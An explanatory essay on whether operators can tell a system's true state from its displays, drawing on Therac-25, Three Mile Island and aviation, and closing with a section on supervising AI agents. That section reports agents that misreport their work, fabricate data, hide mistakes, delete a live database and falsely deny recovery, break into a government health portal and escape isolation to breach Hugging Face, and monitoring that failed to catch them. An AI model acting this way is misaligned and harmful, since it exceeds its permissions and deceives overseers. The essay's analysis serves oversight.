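The manual is simpler. In it, the button turns the heater on and off, and a beep while the heater is off means the heater has locked and needs a technician. The manual doesn't cover a beep during heating.

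The analyst starts with the heater off and an operator who believes that it is off. She presses the button. The heater is now heating with its thermostat, and she believes that it is heating. From here the descriptions can come apart in three ways:

- The heater reaches its temperature and beeps. The manual has no such event, so the operator has no rule for what has happened. Degani and Heymann call this a *blocking state*.
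- She presses the button to turn the heater off, and presses it again before it has cooled. The heater is running without its thermostat, and she believes that it is heating normally. This is an *error state*, because she takes an unacceptable state for an acceptable one.
- She presses the button to turn the heater off, and it cools and beeps. It is safely off, but she believes that it has locked. This is also an error state, in the opposite direction.

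The operator who misses the lost thermostat has both failures, like the trusting pilot with the "wheels up" lamp. The one who calls a technician for a heater that is merely off has unsound knowledge, though she has not missed any danger. The operator who hears an unexplained beep lacks a rule. She may not believe anything false at first, but she does if she ignores the beep and still thinks the heater is on. Degani and Heymann call an interface or manual "inadequate" if it allows any of these mismatches, so their term covers both failures that Moses and Shamo separate.

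Unlike the strict definition of soundness, their test doesn't count a false belief as an error if the believed and actual states are both acceptable. After the second press, for example, the test allows the operator to believe that the heater is off when it is still cooling down. That seems sensible, as long as the analyst also checks the next press, where the same false belief leads her to restart the heater without its thermostat.

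The method also has trouble representing doubt. The operator in this example always believes that the heater is in one particular state. To represent an operator who thinks "it's either off or still cooling", the analyst has to add that uncertainty to her description as a further state.

To decide whether a mismatch is the fault of the manual or the heater, the analyst can replace the manual with a complete description of the machine and run the test again. An operator who had memorized the heater's table could track its state perfectly from the presses and beeps, provided she had been there from the start, so the manual is at fault and a better one would be enough. But suppose the heater didn't beep when it finished cooling. After turning it off, an operator couldn't tell by listening whether it was off or still cooling, or whether the next press would start it with the thermostat. A manual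 could solve that problem only by telling her to wait an hour by the clock.

### Looking for missing or wrong feedback

Both tests require a complete list of states, which engineers rarely have early in a project. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) requires less information. Nancy Leveson, who had investigated the Therac-25 accidents, developed it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to find hazards in systems that combine people, software and equipment.

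An STPA analyst begins with the losses she wants to prevent and the dangerous conditions that could lead to them. She then draws the system as a set of controllers, each of which gives commands to something below it and gets feedback from it. For each command, she asks when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, she asks why a controller might do any of these things. Often its model of what it controls is wrong, so she looks for feedback that is missing, wrong or late.

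For the Therac-25, the loss is an injured patient, and one dangerous command is "B" when the beam doesn't match the prescription. An operator might press it because she believes the machine has processed her edit. She believes this because the screen shows "beam ready", which may be wrong, and "verified", which sounds more reassuring than it should. According to *The Operator Interface*, "verified" meant that the values the operator had set by hand in the treatment room matched those she had typed. It did not confirm that the computer had set the beam correctly. A paper test that recorded the message simply as "verified" could easily miss that it was true only of the hand-set values.

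Asking the same questions about "P" reveals the false dose reading, the unexplained malfunction code and the broken audio monitor. Leveson and Turner argued in a 1993 article, quoted by Create Digital, that a company cannot leave such checks to operators unless it gives them some means of detecting errors. STPA provides a list of questions for checking whether a design meets that requirement.

It can also cover information from beyond the console. A hospital that decides whether to keep using a machine is a controller too, and its feedback includes what the manufacturer tells it about other hospitals. After a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed strange burns, the hospital wrote to the manufacturer, AECL. The company replied in February 1986 that the machine could not have caused them, and that there had apparently been no similar injuries elsewhere. Patients in Georgia and Ontario had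 suffered overdoses the year before. The physicist in Tyler says that AECL told him much the same after the first accident there. The staff at both hospitals had false information about the machine's record.

STPA does not prove anything about a design, however. Two analysts may draw the controllers differently or think of different reasons for a dangerous command, and neither can show that her list is complete. An engineer could sensibly start with STPA, which is good at suggesting which states belong in the table, and then use Moses and Shamo's method, which can show that no operator could tell two of those states apart.

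### Letting a computer search

AECL said it had tested the Therac-25's software for 2,700 hours, but its quality assurance manager later explained that this meant 2,700 hours of use. Ordinary use rarely includes a quick correction at the moment that triggers the fault. The physicist in Tyler had to practise before he could type fast enough to produce it at will. At the University of Chicago, students learning on the related Therac-20 made more kinds of mistakes than experienced operators and corrected them in stranger ways. They kept blowing the machine's fuses, and a physicist traced this to the same bug.

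A computer can try all of these sequences in a model of the system. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, a 2013 review by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, describes two ways to check them. In model checking, a program searches every state the model can reach. If it finds one that breaks a rule, it prints the steps that led there. In theorem proving, an expert guides a program through a proof, which takes more skill but can handle systems with too many states to search.

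The rules researchers check don't always concern what the operator knows. Campos and Harrison, whose work the review describes, divide these rules into four types. One type covers whether the interface can reach a given state. For a medical syringe pump with 54 interface states, they asked how to get from each state to every other, which makes 2,862 questions. Another, visibility, requires that an action eventually produce visible feedback. The Therac-25 would have passed a simple visibility check for edits, because the operator's correction appeared on her screen even though it had not taken effect on the beam.

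To test for indistinguishable states, an engineer can have the program run two copies of the system and search for a pair of states with the same screen, one acceptable and the other not. The nine states of the Therac-25 give only 81 pairs to check, and the program would quickly find the two treatments. If the engineer also requires the two copies to show the same screens at every earlier step, the program would find no such pair, for the reason given above. This second search assumes that the operator remembers the earlier screens, so the engineer can compare the two results to see whether the design depends on the operator's memory.

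Proofs can also include beliefs that may be false. In *Dynamic Doxastic Differential Dynamic Logic for Belief-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems*, Martins, Platzer and Leite (2019) developed a logic that separates the true state of the world from a pilot's beliefs about it. In their simplified example, the pilot chooses once a second whether the aircraft climbs or descends at 1,000 feet per second. A design that ignores belief would allow a descent whenever the aircraft is above 1,000 feet. But the pilot has only an altimeter to judge altitude, and it may be wrong by up to a known amount.

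In their version, the pilot considers every altitude within that margin of the true one to be possible. He may always climb, but he may descend only if each of these altitudes minus the margin is above 1,000 feet. The true altitude is one of them, so the aircraft can't reach the ground before his next choice.

The two failures affect this rule differently. If the altimeter's error is larger than the pilot has been told, his knowledge is unsound. The true altitude may not be among those he considers, so the proof no longer guarantees his safety. If the error is large but he knows how large, his knowledge is sound but inadequate. He can seldom be sure that a descent is safe, so he has to keep climbing. Martins and colleagues note that when beliefs aren't accurate enough for an informed decision, safety may depend on cautious actions such as flying straight and level.

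### Too many states, and states that nobody listed

These methods work best on small systems. A control panel with 20 on-off settings has about a million possible states, and comparing every pair would take about a trillion comparisons. Researchers can avoid much of this work, but Bolton and colleagues still describe the growth in the number of states as a major obstacle in their review. Quantities that vary continuously, such as pressure or temperature, are even harder to handle. At the time of the review, the available techniques could handle models with no more than about half a dozen of them. Engineers therefore have to simplify their models, and may leave out the detail that matters. If Moses and Shamo had treated processing a prescription as instantaneous, their model would not have included a fast edit, and the machine would have passed the test.

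The operator is even harder to model than the machine. Wang and Pinto point out that engineers can model machines because they design them. A model of the operator has to account for psychology and social behaviour, which are hard to describe formally. They write that safety analysts have traditionally left the operator out, except as someone who might limit the damage when the equipment fails. Simulation can use looser models of people, but it tests only the situations somebody chooses to run. Proof covers every situation in the model, but its result is only as reliable as the model's assumptions about what the operator believes.

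The first five steps of the paper test largely avoid this difficulty, as long as the engineer makes generous assumptions about what the operator can perceive and remember. The sixth step is less reliable, because an analyst who takes the mental model from the manual tests the design only for an operator who believes the manual. The Therac-25's manual did not explain the malfunction codes, so operators learned their rule for Malfunction 54 from experience, and an analyst would have had to watch them work to discover it.

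None of the methods can compare states that nobody has thought of. AECL's March 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It gave the computer a one in 100 billion chance of selecting the wrong energy, without justifying the figure. After the overdose in Hamilton, the company suspected a faulty switch that reported the position of the turntable. It changed the design so that one faulty switch could no longer make the computer misread the position, and told hospitals that its analysis showed an improvement of at least five orders of magnitude. But it had never reproduced the fault, and Leveson and Turner think the cause was probably in the software. The staff at Yakima cited the claimed improvement to explain why they had not suspected the machine.

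## What repairs each failure, and at what cost?

After the overdose in Hamilton, AECL guarded the Therac-25 against a faulty switch, although the fault was probably in the software. An engineer trying to repair an operator's knowledge can also fix the wrong problem. If the operator believes a false reading, she may explain away what a new gauge shows, so the engineer has to correct or remove the false reading. If she has no reading at all, checking the existing gauges more carefully won't provide one.

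### Two repairs after Three Mile Island

The operators at Three Mile Island had both problems, and US regulators required a repair for each. The false belief came from a lamp that showed the command sent to the relief valve, not the valve's position. According to NRC's *Task IID Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements*, the remedy was to require every plant with an operating licence, and every applicant for one, to show the position of these valves in the control room.

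According to an NRC review, relief valves in plants built by Babcock & Wilcox, which made the Three Mile Island reactor, had opened about 150 times and stuck open three times. These figures suggest that an operator who took a dark lamp to mean "shut" under the old design would be wrong after about one opening in 50. The estimated result was a small loss-of-coolant accident about once in ten reactor-years, unless operators suspected a leak and closed the block valve, a second valve that can stop it.

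Sensing a valve's position can be harder than sensing its command. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, some valves have no external stem for an instrument to follow, and a thick valve body can interfere with ultrasound. Another approach is to detect the noise of escaping steam. EPRI's *Acoustic Monitoring of Relief Valve Position* (1980), an interim report for the US electricity industry's research institute, describes tests of this method on six types of valve. According to the abstract, the signal was 100 to 1,000 times greater with the valve open than with it shut. Because the sensor responds to the flow, it can detect a valve that stays open after a command to close.

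No display showed the operators how much water was left to cool the reactor core. *Post-implementation review of inadequate core cooling instrumentation* lists what the NRC required afterward, including an "unambiguous indication of the approach to and existence of" inadequate cooling. A display meets that requirement only if it never gives the same reading for a badly cooled reactor as for a well-cooled one. The instruments also had to work whatever caused the inadequate cooling, even when the pumps were circulating a mixture that was mostly steam.

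No single instrument could do this, so plants needed several. NRC's *Cost/Benefit Study of Design Requirements for Inadequate Core Cooling Instrumentation* (1982) collected estimates from the industry for adding them to existing plants:

| Instrument | What it shows | Average cost | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core-exit thermocouples | Temperature where the coolant leaves the core | $2,148,000 | $648,000 to $6,280,000 |
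| Subcooling margin monitor | How far the coolant is below its boiling point | $325,000 | $70,000 to $500,000 |
| Inventory trending | Whether the reactor is losing water | $3,176,000 | $1,530,000 to $5,280,000 |

The averages add up to about $5.6 million per plant in 1982 dollars. They are rough because the staff's sample was small and not necessarily representative, and because one plant's estimate for inventory trending had risen from $1.6 million to $5.28 million within a few months.

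Adding an instrument late can cost far more than planning for it. At Beaver Valley Unit 1, inventory trending required extensive new cabling inside the containment building, at an estimated cost of $3,694,000. A newer plant, where the need was clear early in the licensing review, installed a similar system for $878,000.

The study also estimated how much plants could save with less robust instruments. Omitting the backup channel for the thermocouples would save about 21 per cent, or $450,000 on an average installation. The NRC staff advised against this because a plant required to keep one channel working would have to shut down whenever its only channel failed, and the lost production would cost more than the plant had saved. Omitting earthquake protection would save 14 per cent, but a large earthquake might cause the kind of accident the instruments were installed for.

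One industry group proposed replacing the pressure indicators with ones that had a second scale showing the temperature at which water boils at each pressure. An operator could compare that temperature with the measured one to see how close the coolant was to boiling. The estimated cost was $5,000, much less than that of a subcooling monitor. The second scale supplies a rule that the operator would otherwise have to remember or look up, but it adds no measurement.

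Training can supply such a rule without new hardware, provided that the display already distinguishes the states. At Texas City, the board operator could have caught the false level reading if he had also known the level at which his second alarm should sound. But a plant has to teach the rule to each new operator, who may not recall it when she needs it years later, whereas a scale on the dial is always visible.

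The new instruments still left operators without some of the knowledge they needed. In a 2013 notice, the NRC reported a petitioner's argument that core-exit thermocouples would still be the main tool for detecting inadequate cooling in a severe accident, and that operators would not know the temperatures inside the core. Level instruments can also be inaccurate. *Instrument Accuracy in Reactor Vessel Inventory Tracking Systems*, by Anderson, Anderson and colleagues at Oak Ridge and the NRC, examines this problem. If a level instrument reads high during an accident, it gives operators a false belief about the water level in place of missing knowledge, as the gauge at Fukushima did.

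### Checking a reading before anyone sees it

Even a sensor that measures the right thing can fail. The FAA's guidance on displays recommends checking sensor data for range, staleness and validity where possible. A range check rejects impossible values, a staleness check rejects values that are too old, and a validity check can use the sender's indication of whether the data are good.

The Royal Majesty's autopilot lacked the last of these. The level reading at Texas City would probably have passed all three checks, because it stayed within its range and kept changing, as a correct reading would. Only a comparison with another source could have revealed the error.

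When a system detects that primary flight information is wrong, the FAA wants it to keep the crew from using the false value. The system can remove the value or put an "X" through the failed display. The agency adds that whatever flags the error should be independent of whatever caused it. If a processor has miscalculated the altitude, it should not also decide whether to cross the altitude out. A second processor of the same type may not be enough, because both could have the same flaw.

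The rule also applies when alarms fail silently. In Ohio in 2003, operators took more than 90 minutes to suspect that their alarm system had stopped working. A separate computer could have checked for a routine message from that system every minute and alerted the operators when one failed to arrive. They could not rely on the alarm system to report its own failure, because a fault that stops its alarms may also stop that report.

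### What blanking buys

Removing a doubtful reading leaves the operator with a gap she knows about instead of a false belief. Some invented figures illustrate what she gains and loses.

Suppose a display shows the reading from one sensor, which gives a plausible but false value once in 100,000 hours. An engineer adds a second sensor with the same error rate and a comparator that blanks the display when the two disagree. The comparator fails to blank the display in one of every 1,000 disagreements.

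| Arrangement | False reading on display | Blank display |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 100,000 hours | None from this cause |
| Two sensors and a comparator, with independent errors | About 1 in 100 million hours | About 2 in 100,000 hours |
| The same, but 1% of errors strike both sensors alike | About 1 in 10 million hours | About 2 in 100,000 hours |

In the second row, a false value from the first sensor stays on the display only if the comparator also fails, so false readings become 1,000 times rarer. But an error in either sensor now blanks the display, so half of the blanks remove a correct reading.

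The failure in the third row limits the benefit. When both sensors give the same false value, the comparator cannot detect it. This happens once in 10 million hours, ten times as often as the comparator's own failures let a false value through, so a better comparator would hardly help. The engineer should instead find a second sensor that works on a different principle, so that a single cause is less likely to affect both.

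Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on what the operator can do without the display. The operator in the earlier example usually has another source of information, and she fails to recover from 82 per cent of false readings and 10 per cent of blanks. With one sensor, she fails to recover about 0.82 times in 100,000 hours, while with the comparator she has two blanks in that time and fails about 0.2 times.

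If she never has another source, the comparator doubles her failures, from one to two in 100,000 hours. Having another source available may not be enough either, because people who are used to one instrument can find it hard to switch to a backup when that instrument fails.

A third sensor can reduce the number of blanks. The FAA says standby instruments can replace the main ones or act as an independent third source when the main ones disagree. If the third sensor matches one of the other two, the system can ignore the one that differs and keep the display. But the FAA warns that an integrated standby display may connect to many parts of the aircraft, including power supplies and air-pressure ports, and that the manufacturer has to show that these connections don't undermine its independence. On flight 447, ice affected the standby airspeed reading as well as the main ones.

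The engineer also has to decide how much disagreement to allow, since two good sensors rarely give the same value. If a comparator blanks the airspeed whenever two readings differ by 2 knots, it will remove many good readings. If it blanks the airspeed only at a difference of 40 knots, the crew may fly for some time with an error of 39 knots. Requiring the disagreement to last for a set time before blanking would avoid some needless blanks, but it would also leave a false value on the display for longer. The FAA cautions against excessive delay, particularly for alerts.

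### Showing the doubt

A display could also keep the reading and show how far to trust it. Suppose a pilot must stay above 1,000 feet. If her altimeter shows "1,500, give or take 300", she knows she is at 1,200 feet or higher. If it shows "1,500, give or take 600", she knows she might be too low. She could learn neither of these things from a blank display, and a bare "1,500" would look the same in both cases.

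Displaying a margin of error works only for errors that the system can estimate. Nobody at Texas City had calibrated the level sensor for the hot liquid in the tower, so any margin on the display would probably have been far too narrow. A narrow margin around a false value could make an operator more confident in that value than if the display had shown no margin.

She also has to notice the warning. The letters SOL and DR on the Royal Majesty's receiver accurately showed the quality of the data, but the officers did not notice them, and the radar map showed no such warning. A warning about doubtful data should probably appear on every display that uses the data, next to the value that people act on.

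Another method is to show how readings relate to one another, so that operators can see when they don't fit. Ecological interface design does this by displaying the physical relationships in a system as well as the separate measurements. A display of this kind at Texas City might have shown that far more liquid was entering the tower than leaving it. But it would have relied on the plant's sensors, including the one that wrongly showed liquid leaving, and a display that combines four readings can be wrong when any one of them is.

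Dal Vernon Reising and Penelope Sanderson investigated how much ecological displays depend on their instruments, which was also the subject of Reising's doctoral thesis, *The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators* (1999). Earlier experiments had assumed that all the data the display needed would be available and reliable. In Reising and Sanderson's experiments, people diagnosed failures in an industrial process using either an ecological display or a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments, with either the fullest useful set of instruments or only the minimum.

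People diagnosed failures best with the ecological display and the full set of instruments. The display's effect depended on which set of instruments it had, and showing relationships on the screen does not make up for missing measurements. An engineer who tests a new display with every sensor present therefore can't assume that it will help as much in a plant with fewer.

*Ecological interface design*, a study of air traffic control, describes similar concerns about what happens to these displays when a sensor is wrong. It tests how making the links between the displayed quantities explicit affects people's ability to detect a failed sensor.

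### The price of one more indicator

Moses and Shamo say in a footnote that they do not recommend adding a display element for each fact an operator needs to know, and they doubt that doing so would be viable. Every addition takes space and attention from something else on the panel.

Alarms are especially burdensome because they interrupt people. If a control room has 1,000 alarms and each sounds falsely once a year, the operators will hear nearly three false alarms a day. Suppose an engineer adds an alarm for a fault that occurs once in ten years. If it too sounds falsely once a year, ten of every eleven soundings will be false. The operators may then respond to it more slowly even when it is right, as Dixon's students did with an alarm prone to false alarms. During an accident, many alarms may sound at once, and the operators will have to pick the new one out from the rest.

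The new indicator can also be wrong. NRC staff had the Nuclear Safety Information Center search plants' event reports for problems with valve position indicators, such as a shut valve that appeared open. In 1985 the staff concluded from the results that such errors were too rare to justify changing how the agency interpreted its rules on checking valve positions. This is reassuring, but the search could find only errors that somebody had noticed.

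The relief valve indicators led to a dispute over cost. In a boiling-water reactor, a different type from the one at Three Mile Island, a stuck relief valve causes a mild loss of pressure and power. The BWR Owners' Group's *Regulatory Relaxation for the Post Accident SRV Position Indication System* (2004) asked the NRC to relax the indicator requirement for these reactors, arguing that the separate indicators had no identified safety benefit.

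The owners reported bad experiences with acoustic monitors. One plant had paid more than $2.5 million to replace its system with another kind. Workers at some plants had to disconnect and store the monitors' cables during maintenance, which increased their exposure to radiation. Under the original rules, a plant could also have to shut down if a position indicator failed. In the 1990s the NRC repeatedly gave plants permission to keep running, and later rules allowed plants to drop the shutdown requirement.

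The owners' main argument is good, although they had an obvious interest in the answer. Operators of these reactors watch the reactor's pressure and the temperature of the pool that receives the steam, and their emergency procedures rely on those readings. If those readings already show every state in which the operators must act, the valve indicator isn't needed to meet the detection condition. The owners' other argument, that temperature sensors on the discharge pipes also show when a valve is open, is weaker, because Three Mile Island had an awkwardly placed temperature reading on its drain pipe and it did not lead the operators to the stuck valve in time.

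The claim of "no identified benefit" is also weaker than it sounds. The BWR Owners' Group says it could not calculate how removing the indicators would affect the risk, because its members' risk assessments did not include them. Some members planned to keep their indicators as ordinary equipment because they found them useful in normal operation.

### Taking the decision away from the operator

Sometimes harm happens too fast for the operator to use better information. An engineer can instead add an interlock, a device that blocks an action or stops the equipment unless a condition holds. Moses and Shamo suggested a lock of this kind for the Therac-25, which would take effect after an edit.

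A steam boiler's operator can judge its water level from a gauge on the water column, a chamber connected to the main drum by pipes. If somebody closes a valve in one of those pipes, the gauge may show plenty of water while the drum runs dry. A boiler rule published by the Wisconsin Legislature requires an interlock that stops the fuel supply and prevents firing whenever the valve between the drum and the column is not fully open. The operator then no longer has to remember that a normal reading might come from a gauge cut off from the drum.

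The same rule prohibits hand firing and allows solid fuel only when it is burned in suspension, probably because a bed of coal keeps burning after the fuel supply stops. An interlock is useful only if its action makes the system safe soon enough.

An interlock also needs correct information. By Moses's principle, if the valve must be open before the burner fires, the burner's controls must know that it is open. A position switch stuck at "open" would give the controls false information, just as the gauge does the operator. The engineer therefore has to measure the valve's actual position, not the command sent to it, and look for causes that could affect both the valve and the switch. MCAS on the 737 MAX shows the danger of automatic action on bad data, although it was not an interlock.

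Before choosing an interlock, the engineer should also consider what happens when it is triggered by mistake. Suppose that an aircraft's landing gear fails to lock once in 100,000 landings, and that its sensor wrongly reports unlocked gear once in 10,000. An interlock that prevented landing would block about ten safe landings for every unsafe one. A boiler interlock with a similar record would leave its owner without heat on some mornings, but an aircraft that can't land will run out of fuel. Its designers therefore give the pilot a warning and leave her free to land.

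## What changes when the supervised system is a learned model?

A boiler's designers know what each valve is for, so they can decide which ones an interlock should check. A learned model gets its behaviour from training on examples, and its developers usually can't say in advance what it will do with a new input. Image classifiers and chatbots are learned models, and so is much of the software in cars with driver assistance. An AI agent is a learned model that can also take actions such as running programs, editing files or visiting websites.

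A person supervising such a system relies mainly on four kinds of indicator:

- A confidence score is the system's estimate of the chance that its output is right.
- An explanation is text, or a highlighted part of an image, that is meant to show what led to the output.
- An activity log records what an agent did, such as each command it ran and the result.
- An agent's report is its own summary of its work.

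Confidence scores can leave a supervisor with unsound or inadequate knowledge. Suppose a system reads 1,000 scans and gets 900 right. If it gives every answer a score of 99 per cent, a doctor who believes the scores will underestimate how often it errs. If it gives every answer 90 per cent, the scores are right on average (engineers call them calibrated), but they don't help her find the 100 wrong answers. Calibration can also deteriorate during training. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's scores closely matched its accuracy on a set of exam questions before the last stage of training, but less closely afterwards.

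The software that runs an agent normally writes the log, so the entries tend to be accurate. But a few hours of work can produce a log longer than anyone wants to read. The agent's report is much shorter and is often all the operator reads.

### Work that was never done

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published figures on how often the model misrepresented what it had done or could see. It compared GPT-5 with an earlier model, o3:

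| Situation | o3 | GPT-5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks that were impossible to complete | 47.4% | 16.5% |
| Questions about an image that was missing | 86.7% | 9.0% |
| Ordinary ChatGPT conversations | 4.8% | 2.1% |

The first two situations were traps, so those rates are much higher than a user would normally see. But even at the lowest rate, 2.1 per cent, someone who made 50 requests a week would get about one misleading answer a week, and it might look just like the others. Newer models have replaced both of these, so the figures don't measure today's agents.

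More recent disclosures describe cases without giving rates. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed six instances of unexpected or concerning behaviour, in which its models covered up mistakes, made up data or moved files onto the open internet.

A false report can also discourage an operator from repairing the damage. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI agent when the agent deleted his live database. By his account, the agent told him he could not restore the data. He tried anyway and succeeded, but he would have had no reason to try if he had believed the agent.

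An operator can draw the wrong conclusion from a true report by applying a wrong rule to it. In 2025 METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the projects' tests on 38 per cent of the tasks, but none of it was good enough for the projects to accept as it stood. An operator who took "all tests pass" to mean "ready to use" would have been wrong every time. The operators at Three Mile Island made the same kind of mistake when they took a rising gauge reading to mean that there was too much water.

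### Explanations that leave out the cause

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time.

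A reader who knows that the reasoning may be incomplete has inadequate knowledge of why the model chose its answer. If she assumes that the reasoning includes everything important, she also has a false belief, much like an operator who assumes that a silent alarm means nothing is wrong. The length of the reasoning doesn't help her tell whether it is complete, since Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left out the hint than when it mentioned it.

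A model's explanation of its answer can also be false, even if the answer is right. Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

People may trust explanations for the wrong reason. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers, although the answers were no more accurate. This is a form of automation bias in which the machine's explanation prompts people to trust its answer.

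### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into an Australian government website while researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system.

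OpenAI later explained in an email that the agent had used the portal's public interface to run commands on the server without logging in. It read parts of internal program files, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

OpenAI's security team recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". (Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August.) The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI was looking through past training incidents because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July.

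Since the review found the break-in among past runs, OpenAI must already have had some record of it, but nothing had led anyone there to recognise it. Checking a billion runs at one minute each would take one person about 1,900 years. The record therefore gave OpenAI's staff little knowledge they could use, like the fault messages on flight 447, which replaced one another too quickly to help the pilots.

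It is less clear what the company's monitoring did in June. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the incident had prompted the company to add monitoring, so that staff could stop training immediately if a model used the internet in a way it was not supposed to (Xinhua, *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system*, 2026). His evidence suggests that staff had no such monitoring for this run. A weaker tool may have flagged the run without anyone following it up.

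OpenAI's knowledge was clearly inadequate. It was also unsound if the staff took the lack of an alert to mean that the agents were staying within their limits, since that was false, but not if they had no view about this one run among billions.

The Australian government's own systems also failed to detect the break-in, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that investigators would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the break-in might never have come to light if OpenAI had not emailed the agency that runs the portal. OpenAI sent that email on 10 September to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. The agency's security staff saw it almost 36 hours later in their daily check.

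An alert might not have been enough. On 27 June, eight days after the Medicare break-in, a monitoring tool did warn OpenAI about suspicious activity by other agents. Responders traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. They had the information but misjudged what it called for.

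### Drivers and their assistants

Driver assistance poses similar problems for people with no technical training. The driver has to know whether the system is on and what it can't detect.

NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024. In 111 of the 467 crashes it classified, the car left the road after the driver had inadvertently switched off automatic steering, for instance by moving the wheel. Cruise control could stay on, so the car might keep its speed and feel much as it had before. A driver who missed the change on the display would believe that the car was still steering. The count doesn't show how many of the 111 drivers believed this, since some may have noticed too late or been looking elsewhere.

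In another 211 crashes, the front of the car hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. NHTSA concluded that drivers expected the system to do more than it could. Tesla had already recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger warnings and controls, and NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the recall was enough.

Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise, shows how a driver can lack information about what the car will miss. In January 2025, NHTSA extended its investigation of two fatal crashes in which Ford cars hit stationary vehicles. The agency said the cruise control was designed not to respond to distant stationary objects when the car was travelling at 62 miles per hour or more. Ford chose this design to avoid braking for objects that weren't there, accepting that the system would miss some real ones. Nothing on the display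 warned a driver approaching a stopped car at 70 miles per hour that the system would not respond to it at a distance.

A manual can warn drivers about a limit that the designers know. It is less useful for a learned system that identifies objects from camera images, because the designers may not know which combinations of light, weather and shape will make it fail. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The agency asked, among other things, whether the system could detect when visibility was too poor. If the cameras used for driving also have to detect the glare that blinds them, glare can both cause an error and prevent the system from recognizing the problem.

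### States that nobody can list

The paper test for a display begins with a list of the system's states. Landing gear has three positions, and Moses and Shamo's model of the Therac-25 has nine states. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments can receive 10⁵⁰ different messages of just ten fragments, and an agent's situation also includes every file and website it can reach.

Marking the unacceptable states is just as hard. A request to research medical spending doesn't come with a list of everything the agent must not do. People can often recognise an unacceptable action when they see it, as Australian officials did, but they can't list every such action in advance.

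An engineer therefore can't check the detection condition in every state. She can still show that a design fails it by finding one pair of states that the operator needs to tell apart but can't. Suppose an operator's log contains only the addresses of the sites an agent visits. An agent that reads public statistics from the Medicare portal and one that breaks in through the same public interface could leave identical entries. The operator can't tell them apart, so no training would make her knowledge sound and adequate. A log that included the content of each request could distinguish the two, provided someone or something examined it.

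The engineer has to use samples to estimate how often a design fails. If an agent completes 10,000 test tasks without misbehaving, she can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate of misbehaviour is below about three in 10,000. At that rate, a billion runs would still produce about 300,000 incidents. The estimate also holds only if the test tasks resemble the real ones.

That measures the agent, but the detection condition is about whether the operator notices trouble. The engineer therefore also needs to test her with planted problems, as Skitka did with events that the aid failed to announce. If operators or their monitoring tools catch all 20 planted problems, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent.

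OpenAI ran a small test of this kind after the Hugging Face attack by replaying the recorded activity with new monitoring in place, as Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. But the company already knew about this attack when it was building the system, so a new incident in September is better evidence. Within 15 minutes, the system flagged a model that had reached the live internet, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

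Still, OpenAI reported both successes itself, and incidents that its monitoring misses are much less likely to appear in such a list. The company is also searching its older records for more incidents. Information Age reports that by October it was using about 7,000 processors to review some 50 petabytes of data, and had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents.

### An agent that reports on itself

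Aviation regulators want whatever detects an error to be independent of whatever caused it. When an agent reports on its own work, the same model produces both the work and the report. If the work is based on a misinterpretation of the task, the report's assessment of that work is likely to be based on the same misinterpretation.

Suppose an agent gets one task in ten wrong, and a checker misses one error in ten. If the errors and the misses are independent, the operator receives one undetected error in 100 tasks. But if half of the agent's errors come from a misunderstanding that the checker shares, the checker misses all of those and a tenth of the rest, so the operator receives 5.5 undetected errors in 100 tasks. A second copy of the same model may share the agent's misunderstandings, like a second processor with the same flaw.

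Unlike a gauge's readings, an agent's reports can also be affected by training. If developers reward a model when people or tests judge that it has succeeded, they may also reward it for convincingly reporting success when it has failed. OpenAI tried to remove this incentive in a 2025 experiment. After answering, a version of GPT-5 wrote a "confession" about whether it had followed its instructions, which the researchers rewarded only for honesty. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model misbehaved without admitting it in an average of 4.4 per cent of cases.

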